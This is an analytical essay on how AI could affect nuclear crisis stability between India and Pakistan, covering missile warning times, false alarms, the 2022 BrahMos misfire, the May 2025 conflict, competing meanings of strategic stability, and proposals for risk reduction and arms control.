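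Russian procedures give leaders only three minutes to decide. But if India needed five minutes to send an order and launch, as the United States does, it would be too late even if the prime minister decided instantly. If the missile flew on the ordinary eight-minute arc, with the same radar delay, the prime minister would have about 70 seconds to decide. Mian and colleagues conclude that any response would have to follow a plan made beforehand. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms-control analyst writing for NTI, thinks a warning would be extremely unlikely to reach either prime minister before the missile arrived.

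AI can do little to shorten most of this delay. Software cannot enable a radar to detect objects below the horizon, and although it might speed up tracking, that step takes only about 20 seconds. An infrared satellite, which detects a rocket's heat once it rises above the clouds, would give warning 30 to 60 seconds sooner than the radar. Neither country had such a satellite in 2003, though Topychkanov wrote in 2020 that India was working towards one.

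### Faster analysis and faster operations

AI is more useful before anyone launches a missile. Signs of an attack can build up over hours or days, as aircraft move and units leave their bases, and software can sort those signs faster than analysts can. Sethi accepts that this could give leaders a fuller picture earlier, and so more time to decide. Sial notes that the United States and the Soviet Union were interested in AI for the same reason during the Cold War. She thinks Pakistan needs better early warning because missiles from India would arrive so quickly.

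Both also describe the opposite effect. Sethi warns that machines which find and attack targets faster could push leaders to escalate before diplomacy has time to work. She points out that President Kennedy chose a naval blockade in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 partly because it gave both sides time. Sial fears that AI-aided targeting, combined with short flight times, would lead both countries to keep their forces more ready to fire. Indian and Pakistani experts expressed the same worry about reaction times in the discussions behind SIPRI's *South Asia's Nuclear Challenges* (2021).

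Both effects can occur at once. Suppose Pakistan needs 30 minutes to assess an Indian strike and India needs three hours to prepare the next one. Pakistan's leaders then have two and a half hours to decide what to do. If AI makes both tasks three times as fast, they have 50 minutes. Faster analysis gives them 20 more minutes, but faster Indian preparation takes away two hours.

AI's effect on decision time matters less at the start of a crisis, when political decisions determine the pace. India struck Balakot in Pakistan 12 days after the Pulwama bombing of 2019, and in 2025 it waited 15 days after the Pahalgam attack. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* argues that the early period for deliberation has "shrunk dramatically", but these two crises don't support that, given that the whole Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 13 days. The fighting itself moved quickly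 in 2025. War on the Rocks describes rapid Indian operations once the government had authorised them.

### False alarms and automation bias

Topychkanov is more concerned about the sensors. He expects immature surveillance and early-warning systems, operating close to an adversary, to produce false alarms that nobody has time to check. Even mature systems produce many. According to Mian and colleagues, American systems gave an average of 2,598 warnings of possible missile attack a year between 1977 and 1984, and about 5% of these needed further analysis. In 1980, officers who were supposed to assess a warning within three minutes took eight to establish that it was false, which is long enough for a missile on a low path to reach New Delhi from Pakistan.

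The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a hypothetical sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of the occasions when there is no attack. If an attack is under way on one occasion in 1,000, then 100,000 occasions include 100 attacks, which set off 99 alarms. The other 99,900 occasions set off 999 false alarms, so only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real. If an attack is under way on one occasion in ten, the same sensor gives 9,900 real alarms and 900 false ones, so about 92% are real.

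An officer who sees the same signal should therefore probably dismiss it in peacetime and believe it in a severe crisis. But nobody knows the true likelihood of an attack. A leader who thinks it is one in 10, when it is really one in 1,000, will be 92% confident in a warning that is 91% likely to be false.

Better software that cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the probability that an alarm is real from 9% to about 50%. A second check also helps, especially when the expectation of attack is high. If a second sensor of the same quality, with independent errors, detects nothing, the probability of a real attack falls from 92% back to 10%. Topychkanov fears there will be no time for this check. The two sensors may also share a fault, particularly if the same program interprets both.

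An essay from the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence institution, argues that planners will begin to expect a pre-emptive strike if they repeatedly see it emerge as the best option in AI-run wargames. This is plausible, but the essay's example, in which a strike is the best option in six out of ten simulations, is hypothetical.

Khan also raises automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output. In the peacetime example, an officer who treated every alarm as an attack would be wrong about ten times in eleven. Deception and electronic jamming make this error more likely because they corrupt the data, and the display may still show the same level of confidence. Meegoda cites the best-known counterexample, Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. His case shows that an officer can reject a machine's warning,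 but not how often officers do. Khan provides no measurements for Indian or Pakistani crews, so the size of the bias among them is unknown. Crews could also start to ignore real alarms after frequent false ones.

### The missile accident of March 2022

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile, almost certainly a BrahMos, into Pakistan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* reconstructs the flight from official statements. Pakistan's air force reported detecting a fast object over India at 18:43:43 Pakistani time. It crossed the border at 18:46:45 and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29, having flown 124 km inside Pakistan. The missile was unarmed and hurt nobody.

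Pakistan probably missed the first part of the missile's flight, although it called its tracking "perfect". It placed the first detection near Sirsa, while Indian officials said the launch took place near Ambala, some 175 km away. India's account fits the known location of a BrahMos base. Pakistani officials also thought the missile had been heading for an Indian firing range before it turned, but Indian sources disputed this. A program analysing Pakistan's track would have had the same incomplete data.

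According to Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022), India did not use the hotline between the two armies. Its air force first shut down its missile systems to prevent further launches, and India made no public statement for two days. Unnamed Indian sources later said that India had informed Pakistan, but *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*, from the Pakistani think tank CASS, points out that no official Indian statement mentioned this and that Pakistani officials denied it.

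Pakistan reportedly halted military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and kept frontline air bases on alert until 14 March. Bloomberg's unnamed sources say Pakistan also prepared to fire a similar missile at India, but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong. No official has confirmed this. India first blamed a technical malfunction, then human error. In August it dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. It later told a court that the misfire could have led to a warlike situation, as reported in The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

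Nobody has shown that AI played any part. In an article for CISS, Sial argues that the result could have been catastrophic if Pakistan had used AI-driven air defences that responded on their own. That depends on whether the system could fire back, which could have started a war, or only shoot down the unarmed missile, which would have been harmless. The accident better supports the arithmetic above. A single missile in peacetime was much more likely to be a mistake than the start of an attack, and Pakistan could wait to see what it did. During the fighting of 2025, the same missile would have looked like part of an attack.

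### Fabrications and the problem of showing restraint

In May 2025, false information came from people as well as sensors. Rabia Akhtar describes doctored images, deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of real people), invented battlefield successes and claims of attacks on nuclear-related sites. Pakistan's defence minister denied reports that the country had called a meeting of its National Command Authority, and Akhtar confirms that none took place. Pakistan had mentioned such a meeting as a nuclear signal in 2019, so a false report could have alarmed India.

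Akhtar attributes some of the disinformation to AI but does not identify which items were AI-generated, and people can start a rumour about a meeting without AI. She also does not show that any official believed or acted on any of these items. She argues that fabrications "may compress decision-making time" by making events harder to verify and by putting leaders under public pressure. That is reasonable, but it does not show that AI fabrications affected any military decision in 2025.

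The clearest case of a fabrication reaching a leader dates from 2008. After the Mumbai attacks that year, Sial recounts, a caller posing as India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with military action. Officials eventually identified the call as a hoax, but Sial says it nearly brought the two countries to war. Voice cloning would make such a call more convincing. The caller would still have to get through to the president, though, and calling back on a known number would expose a cloned voice as easily as a human impersonator.

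Accurate information can also mislead. The Belfer Center seminar abstract *Strategic Assurance Dilemma* argues that AI gives a state more information about its adversary's capabilities but leaves it less sure of the adversary's intentions, so "restraint is read as preparation". Suppose India moved aircraft away from the border to calm a crisis. Software might correctly report that the aircraft were now dispersed and harder to hit, but countries also disperse aircraft before they attack. The abstract gives no example of this happening, and better surveillance could equally show that an adversary has not taken the other steps an attack would need. But a program trained mainly to find threats will report the movement more readily than the absence of those steps.

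### Whether leaders must decide in minutes

A strong objection to the argument about flight times is that a country has to decide within five minutes only if it plans to launch before the incoming missiles land, a policy called launch on warning. Under its no-first-use policy, India could order retaliation hours or days after an attack. Pakistan could not get its separately stored warheads ready within 200 seconds anyway. Mian and colleagues wrote in 2003 that a state could instead plan to absorb the attack and then decide, in which case early warning would make no useful difference to its leaders. They also feared that acquiring warning systems would tempt both countries towards launch on warning, but more than twenty years later neither has announced such a policy.

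Sial thinks AI-enhanced warning may yet lead India to adopt launch on warning. The timetable above gives India little reason to do so. AI might shorten assessment, but the order and the launch would still take minutes. India would also risk a nuclear war started by a false alarm in order to save weapons it is already making easier to protect.

The objection is weaker in a crisis than in peacetime, because commanders are most likely to fit the warheads when they expect an attack, which is also when they are most likely to believe a false alarm. India's missile canisters may remove the delay of fitting warheads even in peacetime. The Federation of American Scientists cites former Indian officials who reportedly said that some weapons meant for Pakistan could be ready within seconds or minutes. If so, India could launch quickly, though it would still not need to.

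Submarines also remove the delay, but an adversary that cannot find a submarine cannot destroy its missiles in a first strike, so the government that operates the submarine has less reason to hurry. That government must still be confident that its orders would reach the submarine after an attack. A leader who feared losing the capital and its communications might feel pressed to decide quickly even if the missiles at sea were safe.

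A missile that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead causes a different difficulty, because nobody can tell which it is carrying until it lands. Kristensen and Korda (2025), in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, describe Pakistan's Ra'ad cruise missile as having this dual capability, though they found no evidence that Pakistan had deployed it by July 2025. Even a conventional missile can cause the same doubt. NDTV's *Had 30-45 seconds to react* quotes Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, saying that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a BrahMos fired at Nur Khan air base in May 2025 was nuclear. There is no public evidence that the BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead. Sanaullah also had a reason to stress the danger, because he was arguing that Donald Trump deserved credit for ending the fighting, as a longer quotation in Northeast Herald's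 *Pakistan had 30-45 seconds to respond* shows.

Even if the figure is accurate, Pakistan did not have to decide on a nuclear response in those seconds. It could wait for the missile to land, and did. The decisions that must be made in seconds or minutes are conventional ones, such as whether to fire at an incoming aircraft. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* puts the BrahMos's flight time to Pakistani territory at two to five minutes, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for Pakistan's slower cruise missiles to reach India. AI is therefore more likely to hurry a nuclear decision indirectly, by speeding up a conventional war until one side fears for its nuclear forces or its command.

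### Measures to slow a crisis

Khan proposes that both armed forces adopt "pause-and-verify" rules for automated air defences. Operators would need a second confirmation before adding new kinds of target during an unclear alert. A second check can reduce the estimated probability of an attack from 92% to 10%, which supports the proposal, but the time available for it depends on the threat. A drone flying at 150 km/h takes ten minutes to cover 25 km, which is long enough to make a phone call, while a supersonic missile takes about half a minute. The rule therefore suits defence against drones. It suits decisions to retaliate even better, because a government can delay retaliation without losing the chance to defend itself.

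She also wants a hotline for drone incidents, with agreed procedures for working out who launched what. The 2022 accident shows a phone line is not enough, since India had one and didn't use it. An agreement would work better if it required the side that lost control of a drone or missile to report it within minutes, and named the officer who must call. The two countries already notify each other of ballistic missile tests but not cruise missile tests. A rule on accidents could cover both types of missile. Because voices can be cloned, each side also needs a way to confirm who is calling.

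Sethi's main technical proposal is to "air-gap" launch command from early warning and decision support, so that no electronic connection joins them. A false alarm or a cyberattack on a warning system could then not trigger a launch directly. But a person would still have to relay the information, and could believe a false warning and pass it on. Sethi partly addresses this by suggesting that AI should not draw up leaders' options and that people should be able to slow the process at every stage. She accepts that nobody could verify compliance with these rules, but each country would benefit from following them even if the other did not.

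Akhtar's remedy, which she calls "narrative stability", consists of credible official statements, quick correction of false reports, private channels between the governments and restraint by the media. She also wants the two countries to check facts together in real time. These measures might ease public pressure to retaliate over the course of hours or days, but they are too slow for a missile warning. They also require governments to correct false reports of their own side's victories, which they have little incentive to do during a war.

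The oldest and most radical proposal comes from *When early warning is no warning* (Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2004), which urged India and Pakistan to agree not to install early-warning systems at all, because leaders could not use a few minutes' warning well and could act on it disastrously. Such an agreement is now unlikely, since both countries want radars for air defence and the same radars can detect missiles. A promise never to launch nuclear weapons on warning alone would serve much of the same purpose. India could make this promise without changing its declared no-first-use policy. Pakistan would find it harder, because it would have to trust that enough of its weapons, and someone with the authority to order their use, would survive an Indian attack.

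## Does strategic stability describe India and Pakistan?

SIPRI takes its working definition of strategic stability from Podvig's article "The myth of strategic stability". The definition covers nuclear, conventional and cyber threats to a nuclear deterrent. Other writers have used the term quite differently.

### Narrow and broad meanings

In its narrowest sense, strategic stability means first-strike stability, in which neither side has reason to strike first with nuclear weapons or expects the other to. The Soviet Union and the United States used a similar definition in a joint statement of June 1990. They wanted to remove incentives for a first strike, put fewer warheads on each missile and favour weapons that could survive an attack.

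An example shows the reason for the second aim. Suppose each side has 100 missiles at known locations, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one missile. An attacker with one warhead per missile would use its whole force to destroy 50 missiles, but with four warheads per missile it could destroy all 100 using only 50 of its own. India and Pakistan are both working on missiles that carry several warheads, so in this respect they are moving away from the 1990 standard. However, an attacker would still have to find the mobile launchers.

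The term "strategic stability" grew broader after the cold war. A Russian–US statement of 1994 extended it to nuclear non-proliferation, a ban on nuclear tests and the protection of nuclear materials. Later versions added terrorism, regional wars, organised crime and climate change. Topychkanov thinks first-strike stability may still apply in South Asia but that the broad concept has little application there. That seems right, because if strategic stability requires an absence of terrorism and regional conflict, India and Pakistan don't meet the definition, whatever the state of their nuclear forces.

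Podvig's definition differs from first-strike stability because it concerns confidence. Pakistan might, for example, fear for its launchers and respond only by building more. Neither side would then have a reason to strike first, but Pakistan would lack the confidence that Podvig's definition requires.

### The cold war comparison

Topychkanov lists six features of the US–Soviet relationship, citing a 2009 paper by J. A. Russell on the Middle East:

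- mutually assured destruction, with an implied acceptance of parity
- an agreed process for limiting offensive nuclear weapons
- redundant second-strike forces
- communications for use in a crisis
- confidence-building measures
- acceptance that competition, conflict and rivalry could coexist in the relationship.

Under mutually assured destruction, each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Topychkanov thinks India and Pakistan accept this idea and, implicitly, strategic parity. He notes that both optimistic and pessimistic experts agree that neither country would deliberately start a large war. Their agreement supports his claim about mutual deterrence but is only weak evidence of parity, because a country sure to deliver ten warheads can deter one with a hundred.

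India and Pakistan have similar warhead totals, 190 and 170, but the comparison is misleading because India also has to deter China. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood (2026) calls the relationship asymmetric and complains that Pakistan will not accept the difference in strength. On the Pakistani side, Akhtar considers credibility more important than equal numbers. Neither writer describes a parity that both governments recognise.

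Some Indian leaders have also doubted that the destruction would be mutual. When Pakistan's ruler, Pervez Musharraf, warned in December 2002 that an Indian invasion would not lead to a conventional war, India's defence minister, George Fernandes, replied that India could survive "a bomb or two or more" but that Pakistan would cease to exist. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, attribute such remarks to domestic politics, which is plausible. But India is also building missile defences, and it has no treaty with Pakistan limiting them, as the superpowers had with each other from 1972 to 2002.

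They have no agreement limiting nuclear weapons either. In 2011 officials in both capitals told Topychkanov that each side roughly knew what the other could build and that neither wanted an arms race. He found that Pakistan would like an agreement but India was more concerned about China's arsenal. Dalton and Tandler (2012), in *Understanding the Arms "Race" in South Asia*, argued that the two countries were pursuing "vastly different goals" and were not in an arms race. Sood sees a race, but a predictable one. The lack of limits may therefore matter less than it would have between the superpowers. Russia and the United States have also had no binding limits since their last treaty, New START, expired in February 2026.

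Topychkanov does not compare second-strike forces separately. The superpowers had land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, so they could still have retaliated if one type failed. India's submarine force is unfinished. Its first missile submarine carries the K-15, which has a range of 750 km and can reach Karachi from the Arabian Sea, but not Islamabad, more than 1,000 km inland. Later boats are due to carry a missile with a range of 3,500 km. Sood says Pakistan also has a sea-based force, on surface ships, but Akhtar describes its submarine-launched missile as still in development. Both countries could probably retaliate, because destroying every mobile launcher is so difficult. But Pakistan relies heavily on those launchers and has fewer alternatives if India learns to find them.

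India and Pakistan have channels for crisis communication but often don't use them. A hotline links the two armies' directors general of military operations. According to Yusuf and Zeb, it was not used in the crisis of 2001–02, when India mobilised nearly 800,000 troops. During the 2019 crisis, Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, tried to speak to his Indian counterpart, Narendra Modi, but India told him to send any urgent message through its high commissioner. The United States carried messages instead. The hotline has been more useful after an attack. India told Pakistan's director general of military operations that its 2016 raids had ended, and did the same after its first strikes in 2025.

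Topychkanov also gives no separate comparison for the sixth feature, the coexistence of competition, conflict and rivalry. The superpowers kept negotiating while arming opposing sides in other countries' wars. India and Pakistan have managed this only briefly. In February 1999 India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled to Lahore and publicly wished Pakistan well. A few months later, India discovered Pakistani soldiers on its side of the Line of Control in Kashmir, near Kargil. A later dialogue began in 2004 and lasted until India froze it after the Mumbai attacks of 2008. Modi now maintains that "terror and talks cannot coexist". Meegoda notes that neither superpower suffered terrorist attacks at home that it blamed on the other, which made their rivalry easier to tolerate.

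### Agreements without verification

The fifth feature, confidence-building, rests mainly on four agreements:

| Year | What India and Pakistan agreed |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and to exchange lists of them every 1 January |
| 2005 | To move the military operations hotline to a fibre-optic link |
| 2005 | To give advance notice of ballistic missile tests |
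| 2007 | To reduce the risk of nuclear accidents and unauthorised use |

Topychkanov stresses that none of these agreements provides for verification. This matters less for missile tests, because radar can show whether one took place without notice. Neither side can check that the other's list of nuclear facilities is complete, but a country that leaves a site off its list also gives up the agreement's protection for it. The accident agreement depends most on trust, because a government could hide an accident.

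The 1988 agreement has survived severe strain. India and Pakistan exchanged their lists on 1 January 2002, while their armies faced each other and the hotline was unused. In April 2025, after India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the region's rivers, Pakistan threatened to suspend all bilateral agreements. Sood reports the threat but no suspension of the nuclear agreements. Yusuf and Zeb write that the two countries have "no mutual risk reduction protocols to speak of". This undervalues the yearly exchange of lists, but it fits how the two countries have handled recent crises.

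### The Indian objection about China

Sood explains why Indian writers object to a "South Asian" stability that leaves out China. He argues that India's problem has "always lacked the simplicity of a two-player deterrence equation", and extends the chain of rivalries beyond China to the United States. Topychkanov accepts much of this, writing that the term "strategic stability in South Asia" suits Pakistan's India-centred position better than India's own. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Regional Voices on the Challenges of Nuclear Deterrence Stability in Southern Asia* uses the wider label "Southern Asia" and includes China.

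The objection is strongest on arms limits. If India and Pakistan agreed to hold 180 warheads each, India would also be limiting itself to 180 against China, which had about 600 in January 2025. Even if India set half of its warheads aside for China, Pakistan would still have to count all 180, because India can fire a long-range missile at a nearby target.

It is weaker when applied to a crisis. China has not fought in any of the India–Pakistan crises since 1998, and whether India or Pakistan has reason to strike first depends mostly on the two countries' own forces and fears. But China has not been entirely absent. Sood accepts the disputed claim that China passed live information to Pakistan in 2025.

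India's stance also has diplomatic uses. On 2 November 2026, a United Nations committee voted 180 to two for a draft resolution by Pakistan and Belarus on regional control of conventional arms (The New Indian Express, *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control*, 2026). India voted against it, maintaining its long-held position that arms control is a global issue (Mishra, *India, Israel vote against Pak-backed UN resolution*, 2026). That position reflects a real concern about China, but it also spares India from negotiating limits with Pakistan, a weaker neighbour.

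### What each side wants to keep stable

Pakistani officials often count the conventional military balance as part of strategic stability. Kidwai, the adviser to Pakistan's National Command Authority, said that India tried to "induce strategic instability" in 2019 by bombing Balakot, and that Pakistan's air strikes the next day "restored strategic stability". Neither raid involved nuclear weapons. As Kidwai uses the term, the situation is stable when India cannot attack Pakistan, even with conventional weapons, without facing retaliation. Akhtar similarly calls conventional strength "central to nuclear stability".

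Sood writes that India's nuclear weapons exist to deter nuclear threats, while its conventional forces deal with everything else. In this view, a limited strike on a militant camp leaves nuclear stability intact.

The disagreement is old. The National Interest's *No Surprise* quotes Jaswant Singh, who served as India's foreign minister, rejecting the "sterile doctrines of the Cold War". It also cites Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, claiming that mutual deterrence had served peace. Pakistan thus uses the term "strategic stability" to defend its protection from conventional attack, while India wants nuclear stability that leaves it free to punish Pakistan for terrorism.

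### The conflict of May 2025

The 2025 fighting tested both ideas. After gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Kashmir on 22 April, India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Early on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist bases. It then told Pakistan that it had avoided military targets and would stop unless Pakistan escalated. Pakistan said the strikes had killed 31 civilians and that its forces had shot down five Indian aircraft.

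Over the next three nights, India and Pakistan attacked each other with drones, missiles and artillery, eventually targeting each other's air bases. A ceasefire took effect on the afternoon of 10 May, after American diplomacy and a call between the two countries' heads of military operations. India insists that the two countries arranged it between themselves.

Indian and Pakistani accounts disagree about the final escalation. Sood writes that Pakistan attacked Indian bases on the night of 9 May and that India retaliated against nine airfields the next morning. Yusuf and Zeb write that India hit Pakistani air bases first and that Pakistan responded on 10 May. Each account presents its author's own country as the one that responded. Moeed Yusuf is a former national security adviser to Pakistan's government and is no more neutral than Sood.

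They agree that there was almost no nuclear signalling. The possible exception is a reported meeting of the National Command Authority, which Akhtar says never took place. Yusuf and Zeb say that the prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, called a meeting and then cancelled it. If they are right, the reports of a planned meeting had some basis. Sood says such reports helped to draw in the United States, whose vice president had just called the war "none of our business".

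Akhtar concludes that Pakistan's deterrent worked as intended because, although India carried out limited strikes, the fighting never grew into a general war. The events fit this conclusion, but a single conflict cannot prove it. India announced limited aims at the start, perhaps because of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, but perhaps also because a long war would have been costly anyway. The longer record is also ambiguous, because India and Pakistan fought no full-scale war in the 27 years between 1971 and their 1998 nuclear tests, although both were developing nuclear weapons for part of that time.

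Many analysts explain the pattern with the stability–instability paradox, the idea that when nuclear weapons make all-out war unlikely, smaller conflicts become more likely. According to an article in Herald, a Pakistani magazine, states and armed groups can use lesser violence with more impunity because all-out war would be irrational. Sood thinks Pakistan used its nuclear weapons as cover for seizing territory at Kargil. Akhtar sees India doing something similar with its strikes, which have grown from raids just across the Line of Control in 2016, to an air strike beyond Kashmir in 2019, to attacks on Pakistan's air bases in 2025.

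The paradox applies only partly here, because it depends on both sides believing that a small conflict will stay small. Pakistan's doctrine is meant to keep India from believing this. If India were certain that no conventional war could turn nuclear, Pakistan's nuclear weapons would not deter a conventional attack. Pakistan therefore needs some risk of nuclear escalation to preserve what Kidwai calls strategic stability, while India would like limited conflicts to carry no such risk.

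Modi set out India's position in a speech on 12 May 2025, saying that India would answer terrorism on its own terms, would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and would not distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. Akhtar objects that this position treats Pakistan's deterrent as illegitimate even when India is the attacker, and leaves Pakistan to choose between absorbing a strike and escalating. Sood writes that India "cannot claim that it has successfully changed Pakistan's strategic behaviour", and expects the new policy to make the next crisis harder to end.

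Yusuf and Zeb, who studied five crises from 2001 to 2025, hold that the established principles of deterrence apply to India and Pakistan. They argue that the crises look different because both countries direct their threats largely at Washington, hoping it will restrain the other. They add that, unlike the superpowers, neither country has kept its weapons ready to fire, so either would have to take several visible steps before it could make a credible nuclear threat. The Carnegie Endowment's page for the study carries a stronger line, "Cold War logic doesn't apply".

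Yusuf and Zeb also find that provocative nuclear references have declined. Pakistan tested three nuclear-capable missiles in four days in May 2002, but did little of the kind in 2025. They suggest that both sides may have grown more confident in deterrence. The threats may also have stopped impressing India. Either way, the pattern depends on American help and on weapons kept at low readiness, and neither is assured. Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be ‘more dangerous’, analysts warn* (2026) reports fears that outsiders will have fewer chances to contain the next crisis.

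On this evidence, first-strike stability held in 2025, since there is no public sign that either country prepared to use nuclear weapons, but stability in Kidwai's sense plainly failed. Podvig's test is harder to apply. Some Indian accounts say that some of the bases India hit host nuclear assets. American observers and Pakistani sources reject this, but the claim could still weaken Pakistan's confidence in its deterrent.

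### Rules and talks on military AI

The same difference in aims affects diplomacy on AI. Pakistan wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which would restrain a stronger conventional power. India prefers flexible norms that leave it free to keep up with China. The two governments are closer on nuclear command. Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) reports that Pakistan told the Security Council in November that nuclear decisions must remain strictly under human control. India has not endorsed the 2024 Blueprint for Action, which would have been a comparable commitment.

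In Topychkanov's volume, Yanitra Kumaraguru, a Sri Lankan law lecturer and campaigner, calls for a ban on developing, producing and using lethal autonomous weapons. She argues that machines cannot appreciate the value of a life, will fail to tell civilians from fighters in complicated cases, and will make mistakes for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. Her ban would also cover weapons whose operators approve a machine's suggestion without enough time or information to judge it. She cites as a precedent the 1995 protocol that banned blinding laser weapons in advance. She suggests that supporters may have to negotiate outside the existing UN talks on autonomous weapons because those talks work by consensus.

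Such a treaty could attract many countries. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records wide support in the General Assembly, though General Assembly resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does. In South Asia, India's agreement would matter more than the number of countries in favor. Topychkanov adds that nobody has explained how to verify a ban, and he doubts that either India or Pakistan would find one attractive. Pakistan's official support for a treaty is evidence against that doubt, though Pakistan gives up little by supporting one while India refuses.

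The ban would also not cover much of the nuclear problem. A program that finds a missile launcher and shows it to an officer is not an autonomous weapon, and neither is a faulty warning system. Kumaraguru's requirement of adequate time and information would help where an officer has to approve a strike, but it would not make the launcher harder to find.

Meegoda's proposal addresses the dangers of a crisis more directly. He wants China, India and Pakistan to set up nuclear risk-reduction centres like those of Russia and the United States, which exchange notifications through a permanent channel. He also wants an agreement on incidents at sea, modelled on the Soviet–US one of 1972. He prefers legally binding measures because India and Pakistan find political promises easier to evade.

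The events of January 2002 support the idea of such centres. The two governments exchanged their nuclear lists because the exchange was scheduled, but the hotline went unused because using it required a decision. A centre that sent messages every week would make contact in a crisis less of a political concession. It could handle notices of drone flights and missile accidents without requiring either side to reveal how its software works. China's participation is the weak point, as Topychkanov found it unwilling to exchange nuclear data with India. A centre for India and Pakistan alone would be easier to start, but India would probably object to China's exclusion.

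Topychkanov, Sial and Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian contributor to the volume, recommend a regional dialogue on nuclear doctrine that includes AI. Modi's refusal to hold talks rules out an official dialogue for now. Unofficial meetings of experts and retired officials have continued through earlier periods of tension, although Topychkanov says they tend to avoid nuclear weapons and new technology. Participants could usefully begin by discussing the term "strategic stability". An Indian participant could ask which conventional strikes Pakistan regards as threats to its nuclear forces, and a Pakistani could ask how India would keep a search for conventional missiles from looking like a search for nuclear ones.
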